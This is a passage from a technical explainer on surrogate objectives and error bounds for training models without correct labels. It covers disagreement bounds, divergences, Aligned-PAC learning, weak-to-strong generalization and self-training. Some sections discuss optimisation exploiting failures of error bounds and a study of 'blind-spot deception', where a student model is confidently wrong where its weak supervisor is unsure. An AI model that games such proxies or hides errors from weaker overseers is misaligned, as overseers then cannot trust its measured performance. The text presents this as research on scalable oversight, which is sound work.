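# Surrogate objectives for training models when their true error cannot be observed

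## What it means to train against a bound on an unseen error

Training usually compares a machine-learning model's outputs with correct answers and adjusts the model to shrink the difference. When a task comes without correct answers, the developer needs a surrogate objective, a measurable quantity that training optimises in place of the true error. The true error is how often, or how badly, the model is wrong by the standard that matters, whether or not anyone can measure it. Some surrogate objectives come with a bound, which is a proof that the true error is at most a stated quantity.

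Research mathematics is a concrete example. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 preprints, largely the work of an unreleased model, and the next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. About 42% of the main results came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Somebody has to read the proofs of the rest to check them. If OpenAI wanted to train the model to make fewer mistakes in proofs without a Lean version, it could generate as many new ones as it liked, but it would have almost no grades for them.

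In an older use, "surrogate" means a loss that replaces an error which can be measured but is hard to minimise. A classifier's error rate changes in jumps as its parameters change, so developers minimise a smoother quantity instead. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, give the hinge loss as an example. Write the correct label as y = +1 or −1 and the classifier's score as s. The classifier is wrong when the product m = ys is zero or negative. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), is at least 1 in all those cases and never negative, so its average can't fall below the error rate. The log loss, log₂(1 + e^(−m)), has the same property. Both formulas contain y, so anyone who can compute either loss can also count the mistakes and check after training whether minimising the loss reduced them. Neither loss can be computed for the unchecked proofs, because y is unknown.

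The problem is also easier when labels are expensive but obtainable. In *Active Surrogate Estimators*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) buy labels for a few well-chosen test points and use a second model to predict the losses on the rest. They estimate the error of one fixed, trained model, and the estimate isn't an upper bound that training could minimize.

### The general form

Most bounds on an unseen error have roughly this shape, where h is the model in training:

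$$\text{true error}(h) \;\le\; \text{measured term}(h) + \text{distance}(h, \text{reference}) + \text{assumed term}$$

The reference model is an existing model to which the bound ties the new one. The assumed term covers whatever no measurement reaches.

The simplest example bounds the error of a model h using a reference r. If h answers a question wrongly, either r is also wrong or h disagrees with r. So the error of h is at most its rate of disagreement with r plus the error of r. If r is wrong on 10% of questions and h disagrees with it on 5%, then h is wrong on at most 15%. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, but the error of r must be estimated separately, for example from an old test set, or assumed.

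A weak reference model r quickly makes the bound vacuous, meaning correct but useless. If r is wrong on 90% of questions and h disagrees with it on 80%, the bound on h's error is 170%, but no error rate can exceed 100%. A developer can still minimise a vacuous bound, and the model may well improve, but the proof no longer explains the improvement.

For classifiers the rate of disagreement is distance enough. Language models assign probabilities to their outputs, and there the usual distances compare whole distributions. Write π for the new model's probabilities and π₀ for the reference's:

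$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\ln\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}, \qquad \chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)=\sum_x \pi(x)\,\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}-1$$

KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability to the reference's, and chi-squared divergence is the average ratio minus one. Both averages are taken under the new model, and both divergences are zero when the distributions match. If the reference gives an event a probability of 0.01 and the new model gives it 0.5, KL is 0.5 ln 50 + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.99), or about 1.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and chi-squared is 0.25/0.01 + 0.25/0.99 − 1, or about 24. If the reference probability is 0.0001 instead, KL rises only to 3.9, while chi-squared rises to about 2,500.

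A small chi-squared divergence guarantees a small KL divergence. For events with two outcomes, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use the inequality KL ≤ (p₀ − p₁)²/(p₁(1 − p₁)) in an appendix, and its right-hand side is the chi-squared divergence. But a small KL divergence can still come with a large chi-squared divergence, so a limit on KL leaves a model considerable room to frequently do things the reference almost never does.

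### Why the bound must hold for every model that training can reach

Suppose training has lowered the right-hand side of the inequality to 12%. The true error is then at most 12%, though we can't tell whether it is 2% or 11%. This guarantee doesn't require the surrogate to correlate with the true error, but the inequality must hold for the model that training ends with, which nobody knows in advance.

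Training a model to minimize an estimate of its error can make the estimate wrong. Suppose that questions have two possible answers, that the reference is wrong on 10% of them, and that h makes its mistakes independently of the reference. The two models disagree exactly when only one of them is wrong, so the disagreement rate d and the error x of h satisfy d = 0.9x + 0.1(1 − x), which gives x = (d − 0.1)/0.8. This may be about right for a model that was trained separately, in which case 26% disagreement means a 20% error. But if h is trained to make the computed x small, it can only do so by lowering d, and the easiest way to lower d is to copy the reference, including its mistakes. At d = 10% the formula gives an error of zero, while the true error could be as high as 20%. A perfect copy has a computed error of −12.5% and a true error of 10%.

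Independence was a reasonable assumption for models that had not been optimised against it. The earlier one-line bound still holds when a model is optimised against it, because it assumes nothing about h. For the perfect copy, it gives 0 + 10%, which is exactly the copy's true error.

Optimisation tends to find cases where a bound fails. A model whose error the bound understates scores better than an equally good model whose error the bound states correctly, so a search for good scores favours the first. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) describes an attack that deliberately seeks such failures in a published error bound. The attacker makes small changes to the unlabelled test inputs to minimise the bound minus the true error, and a negative difference means the bound has failed.

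Chance alone can produce the same gap. If 1,000 classifiers guess at random on a 20-question true-or-false test, each has a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right, so about six of them will. The best scorer's measured error will probably be 20% or lower, even though its true error is 50%. Choosing a classifier by its score makes the test a poor basis for judging it, though the test would have been sound for one classifier named in advance.

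This difference between one model and all models is central to what Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua call Aligned-PAC learning. PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning is the standard theory of how performance on sampled examples carries over to unseen ones, and they extend it from examples to objectives. Each proxy consists of a loss function, a distribution of examples and a threshold of acceptable loss, and a population of proxies stands in for what the developer wants. In their running example of a self-driving car, one proxy measures how well the car imitates human drivers on ordinary roads, and another measures how often it collides in hazardous situations. Because hazards are rare, a car can improve its average imitation score while handling them worse. Giving each proxy its own threshold rules this out. The error in their theory is the probability that the model fails a proxy drawn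 at random. The theory relies on random sampling, rather than a reference model, to connect the sampled proxies to the rest.

The paper shows how many fresh proxies are needed to check a fixed model, but leaves open the harder question of how many a learner must see to do well on unseen ones. Estimating how much worse the model does on the population than on its training proxies, to within ε and with confidence 1 − δ, takes on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² fresh proxies, and no method can improve on that by more than a constant factor. If the model passes every test, 2 ln(1/δ)/ε proxies are enough to certify it, or 120 when ε and δ are both 5%. The certificate covers failures by more than a chosen margin. For a margin of 0.1 on losses between 0 and 1, each proxy needs 35 examples.

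A developer who uses those 120 results to choose among models needs fresh ones to certify the choice. The alternative is a bound that covers every candidate at once. The textbook method, the union bound, splits the permitted failure probability δ equally among M candidates, which raises the number of proxies needed to 2 ln(M/δ)/ε. For a million candidates that is only 673 proxies. But a network with a million 16-bit parameters has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, which raises the number to about 444 million, and current language models have far more than a million parameters. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua concede that even in ordinary learning the available bounds are often too loose to explain how well neural networks generalise. They also give a training algorithm that repeatedly puts more weight on the proxies the model still fails. Its guarantee holds only if some model meets every requirement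 with a margin and the learner can do well under any weighting, and it covers only the proxies used in training.

Instead of an equal share of δ, each candidate can get a share proportional to the probability that a reference model assigns to it. The penalty is then small for a probable candidate and large for an improbable one, however many candidates there are. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty of this type. Its method maximises accuracy on a set of labelled examples minus a term that grows as the complete set of answers becomes less probable under a pretrained model.

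### Level and improvement

Qiu and colleagues guarantee a minimum accuracy. Other guarantees put a lower bound on how much the new model improves on the reference. Such a bound can hold even when nobody knows how good either model is.

Neither a bound on a model's error nor a guaranteed improvement over the reference model implies the other. A guarantee that a proof-writing model errs on at most 15% of proofs helps a mathematician decide how far to rely on it, but if the reference model erred on 10%, training may have made the model worse. A guaranteed improvement of two percentage points could still leave the error at 58% if it started at 60%.

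The one-line bound says that the error of a model h is at most its disagreement with the reference plus the reference's own error. This sum is smallest when h copies the reference exactly, and it then equals the reference's error, so minimising the bound alone trains h to copy the reference. To produce a better model, the objective must also reward departures from the reference that reduce the true error. Some guarantees for students of weak teachers bound the student's error by the teacher's error minus the disagreement between them. Some results for proxy rewards (measurable stand-ins for the true reward) guarantee an improvement over the initial policy.

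Both kinds of guarantee appear in *Label-free steering* (2026), which covers a method for training a language model on its own majority votes. The model answers a question G times, and the most frequent answer becomes a pseudolabel, a label that a model produces and that training treats as correct. Let K be the number of possible answers and Δ the lead, in probability, of the correct answer over the most probable wrong one. Then

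$$\Pr[\text{the vote is wrong}] \le (K-1)\,e^{-G\Delta^2/2}$$

With four possible answers and a lead of 0.2, the bound for a vote of 16 samples is 218%, which is vacuous because it exceeds 100%. With 200 samples, the bound is 5.5%. This bound limits the level of error, while the improvement guarantee states that a small enough training step raises the reinforcement-learning objective by at least a certain amount. Whether accuracy also rises depends on whether the votes are right.

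### Why some assumption is unavoidable

The bound on the vote holds only if Δ is positive, meaning that the correct answer is already the model's most probable one. If a wrong answer is the most probable, more samples make the vote more likely to be wrong, and this can't be detected from the samples. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) compares voting with using a perfect checker. A model that is right 5% of the time has a 99.4% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 100 tries, which the checker can identify. Voting stops improving because it can't separate correct answers from plausible wrong ones. The same limit applies to the proofs without a Lean version, which have no such checker.

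No method removes the need for some assumption. Suppose two worlds have the same unlabelled questions and the same labelled data from elsewhere. Each unlabelled question has two possible answers, and the correct answer in the second world is always the one that is wrong in the first. A model with an error of 10% in one world has an error of 90% in the other. A method that doesn't use the missing labels receives the same input in both worlds, so it must return the same bound. Any model's two errors add up to 100%, so a bound that is valid in both worlds can never be below 50%.

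*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without assumptions on the classifier, its accuracy on new data is identifiable only if the known facts and the assumptions about the data together determine how labels depend on inputs there. The paper illustrates this with two standard assumptions that contradict each other, label shift and covariate shift. Suppose a medical test flags 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones, and half the patients in the labelled data are ill. The test flags 60% of them overall and is wrong about 20%. At a new hospital it flags only 36%, and either assumption could explain the hospital's unlabelled records. Under label shift, the illness is rarer there, but the test works as before on the ill and on the healthy. Then 10% of the patients are ill, and the test is wrong about 28%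 of them all. Under covariate shift, each result keeps its meaning, so that a flagged patient is still ill three times in four, and only the mix of results has changed. Then the test is wrong about 17% of patients.

More records won't help. *Beyond Discrepancy* (2024) gives an example in which no amount of labelled old data and unlabelled new data can determine which of two ways of classifying the new points is right, because the two possibilities differ only in the labels nobody has. As *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, extra unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of how the inputs are distributed but don't determine which labelling mechanism produced the data. An assumption helps by ruling out some of the possibilities that fit the observations. If the hospital's doctors have independent grounds to believe that the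 illness is simply rarer among their patients, they can get the answer, 28%, without any new diagnoses.

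## Training a strong model on a weak teacher's labels

A developer without correct labels may still have a model that produces imperfect ones. For example, a small model might grade the proofs that have no Lean version and get some grades wrong. A larger model that trains on those grades could learn to recognise good proofs or to repeat the small model's mistakes.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a stand-in for a future problem, in which people supervise models more capable than themselves. They first fine-tuned a small pretrained language model on correct labels, which means that they continued its training on one particular task. This model became the teacher. It labelled new examples, and a larger pretrained model, the student, trained only on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct labels,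 to find the ceiling on what the student could achieve. Their measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher answers 60% of questions correctly and the ceiling is 90%, a student that reaches 75% has recovered half the gap. A student that copies its teacher's answers also scores 60%, so it recovers none of the gap.

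The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. On standard language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80% when the researchers added a loss term that favours confident predictions. Students also beat their teachers at chess puzzles, where the best results came from passing the supervision through models of intermediate size. Results were poorest in reward modelling, which involves predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer. No method worked well in every setting. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-4, but these experiments prompted most of the theory that followed.

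Burns and colleagues' explanation is that the student mostly knows the task already. A pretrained model that can write complicated code probably has some internal representation of whether code does what the user asked, so the teacher's labels only have to bring it out. They also give two reasons their set-up may be easier than the problem it stands for. GPT-4's pretraining text included high-level human work, so the abilities may have been unusually easy to bring out. A small model's peculiar mistakes may also be hard for a student to imitate, whereas a future model will probably have learned in detail how people behave, including the mistakes they make.

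### When misfit measures improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student's error is lower than its teacher's by at least the misfit between them. The misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's, so measuring it takes no correct labels. Their models predict numbers, and a model's error is the average squared difference between its predictions and the truth.

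The theorem requires the set of functions that the student can learn to be convex, which means that the average of any two functions in the set is also in the set. The true function must belong to the set too, and training must find the function in it with the smallest misfit. Then

$$\text{student error} \;\le\; \text{teacher error} - \text{misfit}$$

If the teacher's error is 0.30 and the misfit is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. A developer who doesn't know the teacher's error can't compute this bound, but still knows that the student's error is at least 0.10 lower than the teacher's.

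Fine-tuning only the last linear layer of a network satisfies the convexity condition, because the average of two linear functions is linear. The set contains the true function only if pretraining has produced internal features with some linear combination that always gives the right answer.

This bound subtracts disagreement from the reference model's error, whereas the simple bound for classifiers added it. It does so because the student has already matched its teacher as closely as its set of functions allows. The remaining misfit comes from the part of the teacher's labels that no function in the set can reproduce. Since the true function is in the set, that part must be due to the teacher's mistakes. The proof makes this exact with a version of Pythagoras's theorem for the nearest point of a convex set.

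A student flexible enough to copy the teacher will do so. Its misfit is then zero, and the bound on its error equals the teacher's error of 0.30. The guarantee is therefore useful only for a student that can represent the true function but can't reproduce the teacher's mistakes.

The theorem says that the gain equals the misfit left at the end of training, but it covers only the student with the smallest misfit. A developer therefore can't rely on it to improve a student by raising the misfit on purpose, for example by adding noise to the student. Suppose the student's functions form a straight line, with the truth on the line and the teacher beside it. In the example, the student is the point on the line nearest to the teacher, with a misfit of 0.10 and an error of exactly 0.20. Moving the student along the line until its misfit is 0.15 reduces its error to 0.05 if it moves towards the truth,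 but raises it to 0.45 if it moves away. The formula wrongly gives an error of 0.15 in both cases, and the developer can't tell from the teacher's labels which direction leads towards the truth.

Switching to a teacher with the same error but a larger misfit can produce a better student. If two teachers both have an error of 0.30 and the second leaves a larger misfit of 0.20, the second teacher's student has an error of at most 0.10, because more of that teacher's mistakes are of a kind the student can't reproduce. Charikar and colleagues suggest looking for such teachers. Misfit can be used to compare teachers only when their errors are known, since a much worse teacher can also leave a large misfit.

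In practice, no pretrained network has features that capture the truth exactly. A second theorem covers the case where the best function in the student's set has an error of ε and the student trains on a finite number of labels. It adds correction terms that grow with the square root of ε and shrink with the fourth root of the number of labels. Because of the square root, even a small ε can remove the guarantee. For ε = 0.01 and a teacher error of 0.30, the terms in the proof that depend only on these two numbers are 2ε + 2√(0.30ε), or about 0.13. This exceeds the misfit of 0.10, so the proof no longer guarantees any gain, even though the best available student has a thirtieth of the teacher's error.

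### Predicted and measured gains

Charikar and colleagues first tested the formula on artificial data, for which they knew the correct answers. A randomly generated five-layer network supplied the true features. The teacher learned its features with a two-layer network and the student with an eight-layer one, and both then fitted linear functions for 100 new tasks. The student's gain almost exactly equaled its misfit, both when it had the true features and when it had only an approximation of them.

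The next test used three datasets of molecules, and the task was to predict properties such as solubility. The student was a linear layer on top of MolBERT, a 12-layer network pretrained on molecules, and the teachers were two-layer networks with much less pretraining. Gain again followed misfit closely in the plots. The match was less exact in the detailed figures for Lipop, a dataset on how readily molecules dissolve in fats. In all eight comparisons, the student's error exceeded the teacher's error minus the misfit by 0.04 to 0.17. For the widest teacher, the formula gave a student error of 0.90, but the measured error was 1.07.

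The first theorem rules out such results, so its assumptions probably failed on these data. The second theorem allows them, but it can't be used to predict how large the gaps will be because its constants are unspecified. The formula was still useful for ranking, since the student with the smallest value of teacher error minus misfit also had the smallest true error. To use this rule, a developer needs some correct labels to measure each teacher's error.

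The researchers also swapped the roles, so that the better network taught the worse one. The teacher's labels were then nearly correct, and the misfit equalled the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. The same reversal occurred without a swap when they cut the pretraining data from 10 tasks with 2,000 examples each to 5 tasks with 250 each. With so little data, the eight-layer network learned worse features than the two-layer one and lost accuracy as a student. A misfit of 0.10 can therefore accompany a gain or a loss of about 0.10, depending on which model has the better features, and the larger model doesn't always have them.

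### Choosing among answers

Language models mostly choose among words or answers, and developers usually train them with cross-entropy. For fixed labels this differs from KL divergence only by a constant. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved bounds on both sides for this loss:

$$\text{teacher loss} - C\sqrt{\text{misfit}} \;\le\; \text{student loss} \;\le\; \text{teacher loss} + C\sqrt{\text{misfit}}$$

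Here the losses are KL divergences from the correct answers, the misfit is the KL divergence between teacher and student, and C is a positive constant. Neither bound requires a convex set or a set that contains the truth. In exchange, the upper bound allows the student to be worse than its teacher by a limited amount. The lower bound limits how much the student can improve on the teacher. As training reduces the misfit, both bounds approach the teacher's loss, so a student that agrees almost perfectly with its teacher can't be much better or worse than it.

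A similar result covers calibration, which is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. The student's calibration error, measured on a scale from 0 to 2, can differ from the teacher's by at most 2√(1 − e^(−misfit)). This is 0.62, a loose limit, when the misfit is 0.10, and 0.20 when the misfit is 0.01.

Yao and colleagues then trained students on the same labels for more passes through the data. The models, from the openly released GPT-2 and Pythia families, had to pick the preferred answer from pairs in a harmlessness dataset. As training continued, the students' accuracy fell towards their teachers'. The largest student, GPT-2-XL, dropped below the 90.95% accuracy of its smaller teacher, GPT-2-Base. This is consistent with the upper bound, which does not guarantee that a student will outperform its teacher.

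To recover such a guarantee, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, reversed the KL divergence used as the loss. The usual loss, KL(teacher‖student), averages under the teacher's probabilities, so it becomes very large if the student gives almost no probability to an answer that the teacher gives a fair probability. The reverse, KL(student‖teacher), averages under the student's probabilities and penalizes this much less. Suppose the teacher gives one of two answers a probability of 90%. If the student raises its probability for that answer from 99% to 99.9%, the usual loss grows from 0.14 to 0.37, while the reverse loss grows only from 0.07 to 0.10. A student trained on the reverse loss can therefore favor the teacher's top answer without matching the probability the teacher gives to other answers.

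For a student that minimises the reverse loss over a convex set containing the truth, the earlier guarantee returns in the form

$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{truth}\|\text{student}) \;\le\; \mathrm{KL}(\text{truth}\|\text{teacher}) - \mathrm{KL}(\text{student}\|\text{teacher})$$

The convexity condition is harder to meet for classifiers than for models that predict numbers. A classifier converts the output of its linear layer into probabilities, usually with a softmax. A single linear layer and softmax generally cannot produce the average of two such classifiers' probabilities. Fine-tuning the last layer therefore no longer satisfies the condition automatically, and the theorem describes an idealised student.

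The experiments covered six pairings of GPT-2 models on each of two preference datasets, one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness. In all 12 settings the reverse loss produced a more accurate student than the usual KL loss. In 10 of them, a student trained with reverse KL or reverse cross-entropy at least matched its teacher. In the other two the student was less accurate than its teacher, which the theorem rules out when its conditions hold. On the larger Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, reverse KL raised accuracy by only 0.07 to 0.22 percentage points, or three to nine more correct choices on a test set of 4,000 pairs. The largest gain was smaller than the variation between repeated runs with the usual loss.

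Reverse KL made a bigger difference when the researchers damaged the labels. They swapped the teacher's probabilities for the two answers in a randomly chosen share of the training pairs. With GPT-2-Base as teacher and GPT-2-Medium as student, a single run at each level gave these accuracies:

| Share of pairs swapped | Usual KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.1% | 92.4% |
| 20% | 86.3% | 91.3% |
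| 30% | 81.7% | 90.0% |
| 40% | 72.8% | 80.6% |
| 50% | 54.0% | 45.4% |

With 30% of the pairs swapped, the student trained with reverse KL still chose correctly nine times in ten. Random swaps have no pattern, so the correct majority of labels can outweigh them. At 50% there is no correct majority, and a loss that pushes the student to commit to the teacher's main choice can make it confidently wrong. At that level, reverse KL did worse than the usual loss in two of the three pairings tested.

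### Confident errors where the teacher is unsure

Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, start from a bound for squared loss that makes no assumptions about the student's set of functions:

$$\text{student error} \;\le\; \left(\sqrt{\text{teacher error}} + \sqrt{\text{misfit}}\right)^2$$

For a teacher error of 0.30 and a misfit of 0.10, the upper bound on the student's error is 0.75. Under Charikar and colleagues' conditions, the bound was 0.20 for the same values. The difference is due entirely to the assumptions about the student, and without them the bound allows the student to be far worse than the teacher.

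Each model in the study gives a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly it favours the answer that people preferred, with 0.5 meaning indifference. The study divides the misfit into the average difference between the two models' scores, the variance of each model's scores, and their covariance, which measures how much they rise and fall together. It then tests which of these quantities is associated with blind-spot errors, where the student is confidently wrong, with a score below 0.25, while the teacher's score is between 0.25 and 0.75. The paper calls the share of the student's errors that are of this kind "blind-spot deception", although it doesn't test for intent to mislead.

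Osooli and colleagues compared four ways of training the teacher and student, using Llama models and two preference datasets. The teacher learned either by supervised fine-tuning on the answers people preferred or by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on people's preferences and then trains the teacher to score well on it. The student learned either by supervised fine-tuning on the answers the teacher preferred or by reinforcement learning from the teacher's preferences.

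Across the eight combinations, the variance of the student's scores was the best predictor of blind-spot errors, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The correlation was 0.83 for the bound itself and 0.60 for the covariance between student and teacher. In the most extreme case, where both models were trained with reinforcement learning, 46% of the student's errors were blind-spot errors. Without that case, the correlation for variance was still 0.89.

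Some of this correlation is nearly automatic, because a student whose scores all lie near 0.5 can't make a confident mistake. In the least variable case, the scores had a standard deviation of about 0.12, so a score below 0.25 would be more than two standard deviations under 0.5. In the most variable case, 0.25 was less than one standard deviation under 0.5.

On one dataset, HH-RLHF, the student's variance also failed to identify the combination with the largest share of blind-spot errors. That share was 16% of errors when the teacher was trained by supervised fine-tuning and the student by reinforcement learning. When both were trained by reinforcement learning, the student's variance was higher but the share was only 7%. The teacher's training evidently affects which examples it is uncertain about, and therefore which of the student's errors fall on those examples. The paper describes its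 correlations as exploratory because they are based on only eight combinations, and it does not test whether reducing the variance would prevent the errors.

### How a weak teacher limits the student

A more capable student can learn more functions, so it is more likely to be able to copy its teacher exactly. If it can, an exact copy, mistakes included, achieves the lowest possible loss on the teacher's labels. Any improvement over the teacher must then come from something other than reaching the lowest loss.

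*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) calculates how early stopping can do this in random-feature networks, where the first layer is random and fixed and only the output layer is trained. The teacher and student differ only in their number of neurons. The teacher has a limited number and fits the correct labels as well as that number allows. The student has infinitely many and starts from zero, with no pretraining.

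The student learns the simple, slowly varying parts of the teacher's function first and the finer parts later. Much of the teacher's random error lies in the finer parts, near the limit of what the teacher's neurons can represent. A student that stops training after learning the target but before reaching those parts learns little of this error. If training continues indefinitely, the student ends up with exactly the teacher's error.

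If training stops at the right time, the student's error is on the order of the teacher's error squared, on a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1. For data with 100 dimensions, a teacher with a million neurons and a target of the second degree of complexity, the teacher's error is on the order of 1% and the student's is on the order of 0.01%. Oliveira and Paquette also prove that, in their formulas, no stopping time can bring the student's error below the teacher's error squared. The possible gain therefore depends heavily on the teacher's error. The student can't get below 0.09 with a teacher whose error is 0.30, or below 0.81 with one whose error is 0.90.

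Stopping training early raises the student's misfit to the teacher's labels, but it helps here because the student has learned the target and has not yet fit all of the teacher's errors. Stopping before the student has learned the target would raise the misfit further and make the student worse.

The squared rate holds only when the target has a single degree of complexity and the teacher has enough neurons to learn it. The formulas also treat the random features as Gaussian, an approximation that simulations support but the paper doesn't prove. When a target mixes several degrees and the teacher can learn them all, a suitable stopping time still gives a large improvement, but the best times for the different parts can conflict. In one example, the student's error scales as the teacher's error to the power 5/3. If the teacher can't learn part of the target, even a small part, the best student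 may improve on the teacher by only a constant factor, because it can remove random error in the labels but can't recover what the teacher was unable to represent.

The right time to stop training also depends on the complexity of the target, which a developer without correct labels may not know. Burns and colleagues checked their students against correct labels many times while developing their methods, though they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks.

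Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a limit on how much systematic bias in the teacher the student can tolerate. In their model the correct answer depends on only one direction in the data, so to learn the task is to find that direction. Let φ be an upper limit on how far the teacher's labels shift the average training gradient (which determines each adjustment to the student) away from the gradient under correct labels. Let μ measure how strongly correct labels pull a nearby student towards the true direction. If this pull is reliable for students within an angle θ of the truth, the condition on the teacher is

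$$\phi \;\le\; \mu\sqrt{\frac{1-\cos\theta}{2}} = \mu\sin\frac{\theta}{2}$$

For the three activation functions the paper works out, the proof guarantees a θ between 0.6° and 6.1°. The teacher's bias φ can then be at most 0.5% to 5% of μ, which is a strict requirement. In simulations the reliable region extended to about 50°, which would permit a bias of 42% of μ.

When the conditions hold, the theorem bounds the student's expected squared distance from the truth. As training continues, the bound approaches 2φ²/μ² plus a term proportional to the step size. More labels don't reduce the first term, because it comes from the teacher's bias.

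The theorem bounds the student's distance from the truth, so comparing the student with the teacher also requires the teacher's distance. A teacher outside the reliable region is farther from the truth than the theorem allows the student to be, so the student ends up closer. If the teacher is inside the region, the theorem doesn't establish that the student does better. The teacher fits its own labels perfectly, so those labels exert no pull at its position, and the correct labels' pull there can be no larger than φ. This puts the teacher within φ/μ of the truth, so its squared distance is at most φ²/μ², half of what the theorem allows the student.

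The simulations match the argument about copying. Students that started close enough to the truth soon had lower error than the teacher, and their error then levelled off. With many more training steps, it slowly rose back towards the teacher's.

### How poor pretraining limits the student

The same paper also considers the case where the student is what limits performance. It models pretraining as finding the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most, and the student starts from that direction. This helps if that direction is close to the one that matters for the task.

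A student without pretraining starts in a random direction. In a space of 10,000 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the true one is typically about 0.01, so the student starts with almost no information about the task. Adapting an earlier result, Yao and colleagues show that such a student makes essentially no progress when the number of examples is proportional to the number of dimensions, even if all the labels are correct. It therefore ends up worse than any teacher that has a fixed amount of correct information.

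The result applies to hard targets, where the answer has no average linear or quadratic trend along the true direction. Not every student needs pretraining. Oliveira and Paquette's student beats its teacher without it, but that student has infinitely many random features, and its gain comes from early stopping.

In simulations, a student whose starting direction had a cosine of 0.1 with the true direction never outperformed its teacher, while students that started at 0.7 or more quickly did. Poor pretraining has a similar effect in Charikar and colleagues' theorem, because the best function the student can learn is then far from the truth. This makes ε large, and the correction terms cancel out the guaranteed gain.

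To test whether real language models behave this way, Yao and colleagues took saved copies from across pretraining, 154 of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. They trained a linear layer on top of each copy to choose the preferred answer, using labels from a smaller model such as Pythia-1B or OLMo-1B. Students built on roughly the first 15 Pythia copies were no more accurate than their teacher. With later copies, accuracy rose above the teacher's and then levelled off with some fluctuation. The pattern was similar for both model families and for both harmlessness and helpfulness data.

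The researchers also measured how accurately a linear classifier could identify the correct preferences from each copy's internal activations. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, the classifier's accuracy explained about 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy, and it was a better predictor than the usual pretraining loss. The relationship is close partly because the student was itself a linear layer on the same activations. A developer could use this measurement to judge whether a model is ready to learn from a weak teacher, but training and testing the classifier requires correct labels.

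## Pseudolabels combined with agreement between similar inputs

If a student can copy all of its teacher's mistakes, a loss that measures only agreement with the teacher does not reward correcting them. The same problem arises in self-training, where a classifier produces the pseudolabels used to train its successor. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, note that if the classifier labels all the unlabelled data at once, the successor performs no better than the original.

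A second training signal can discourage a student model from copying errors in its pseudolabels. Similar inputs usually have the same correct answer, so a developer can penalise the student for answering them differently, without using any labels. For example, if a model grades mathematical proofs, renaming the variables in a proof shouldn't change the grade. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proves that the two signals together bound the student's true error if the inputs of each class are well enough connected.

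### Neighbourhoods and expansion

The theory starts from a set B(x) of slightly changed versions of an input x. For an image, B(x) contains every image within a small distance r of an altered copy of x, such as its mirror image. Two inputs are neighbours if their sets overlap, meaning that some input is a small change away from both. The neighbourhood N(V) of a set V contains the members of V and all their neighbours.

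The consistency penalty R(G) is the share of inputs x for which the classifier G gives some point in B(x) a different answer than it gives x. It can't be the whole objective, because a classifier that gives every input the same answer has a penalty of zero.

The expansion assumption concerns the data and not the model. Let Pᵢ be the distribution of inputs whose true class is i. For every set V that makes up at most a share a of the class,

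$$P_i(N(V)) \;\ge\; \min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}$$

With c = 5, any set that holds 4% of a class must have a neighbourhood that holds at least 20% of the class. An isolated cluster holding 3% of the class would break the assumption, because its neighbourhood within the class is only the cluster itself.

A second assumption, called separation, is that the correct answer changes within B(x) for at most a small share μ of inputs. Allowing larger changes to the inputs makes neighbourhoods bigger, which helps expansion, but also makes them more likely to include inputs from different classes. Proofs that differ by one character would be a poor choice of neighbours, because changing one sign can make a correct proof wrong.

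### How correctly labelled neighbours expose a mistake

Suppose c = 5 and the teacher is wrong on 10% of every class. The student is perfectly consistent and disagrees with the teacher on 10% of inputs, as a perfectly accurate student would. Let V be the set of inputs that both models get wrong, and suppose V makes up 4% of all inputs.

By expansion, the neighbourhood of V covers at least 20% of inputs. The teacher's mistakes account for at most half of that, so at least 10% of all inputs have a neighbour in V of the same class and are labelled correctly by the teacher. A perfectly consistent student gives neighbours the same answer, because both answers must match its answer to the input between them. It is therefore wrong on all of this 10%, where it disagrees with the teacher. It also disagrees on the 6% of inputs where it corrects the teacher's mistakes. Total disagreement is at least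 16%, which contradicts the 10% assumed at the start.

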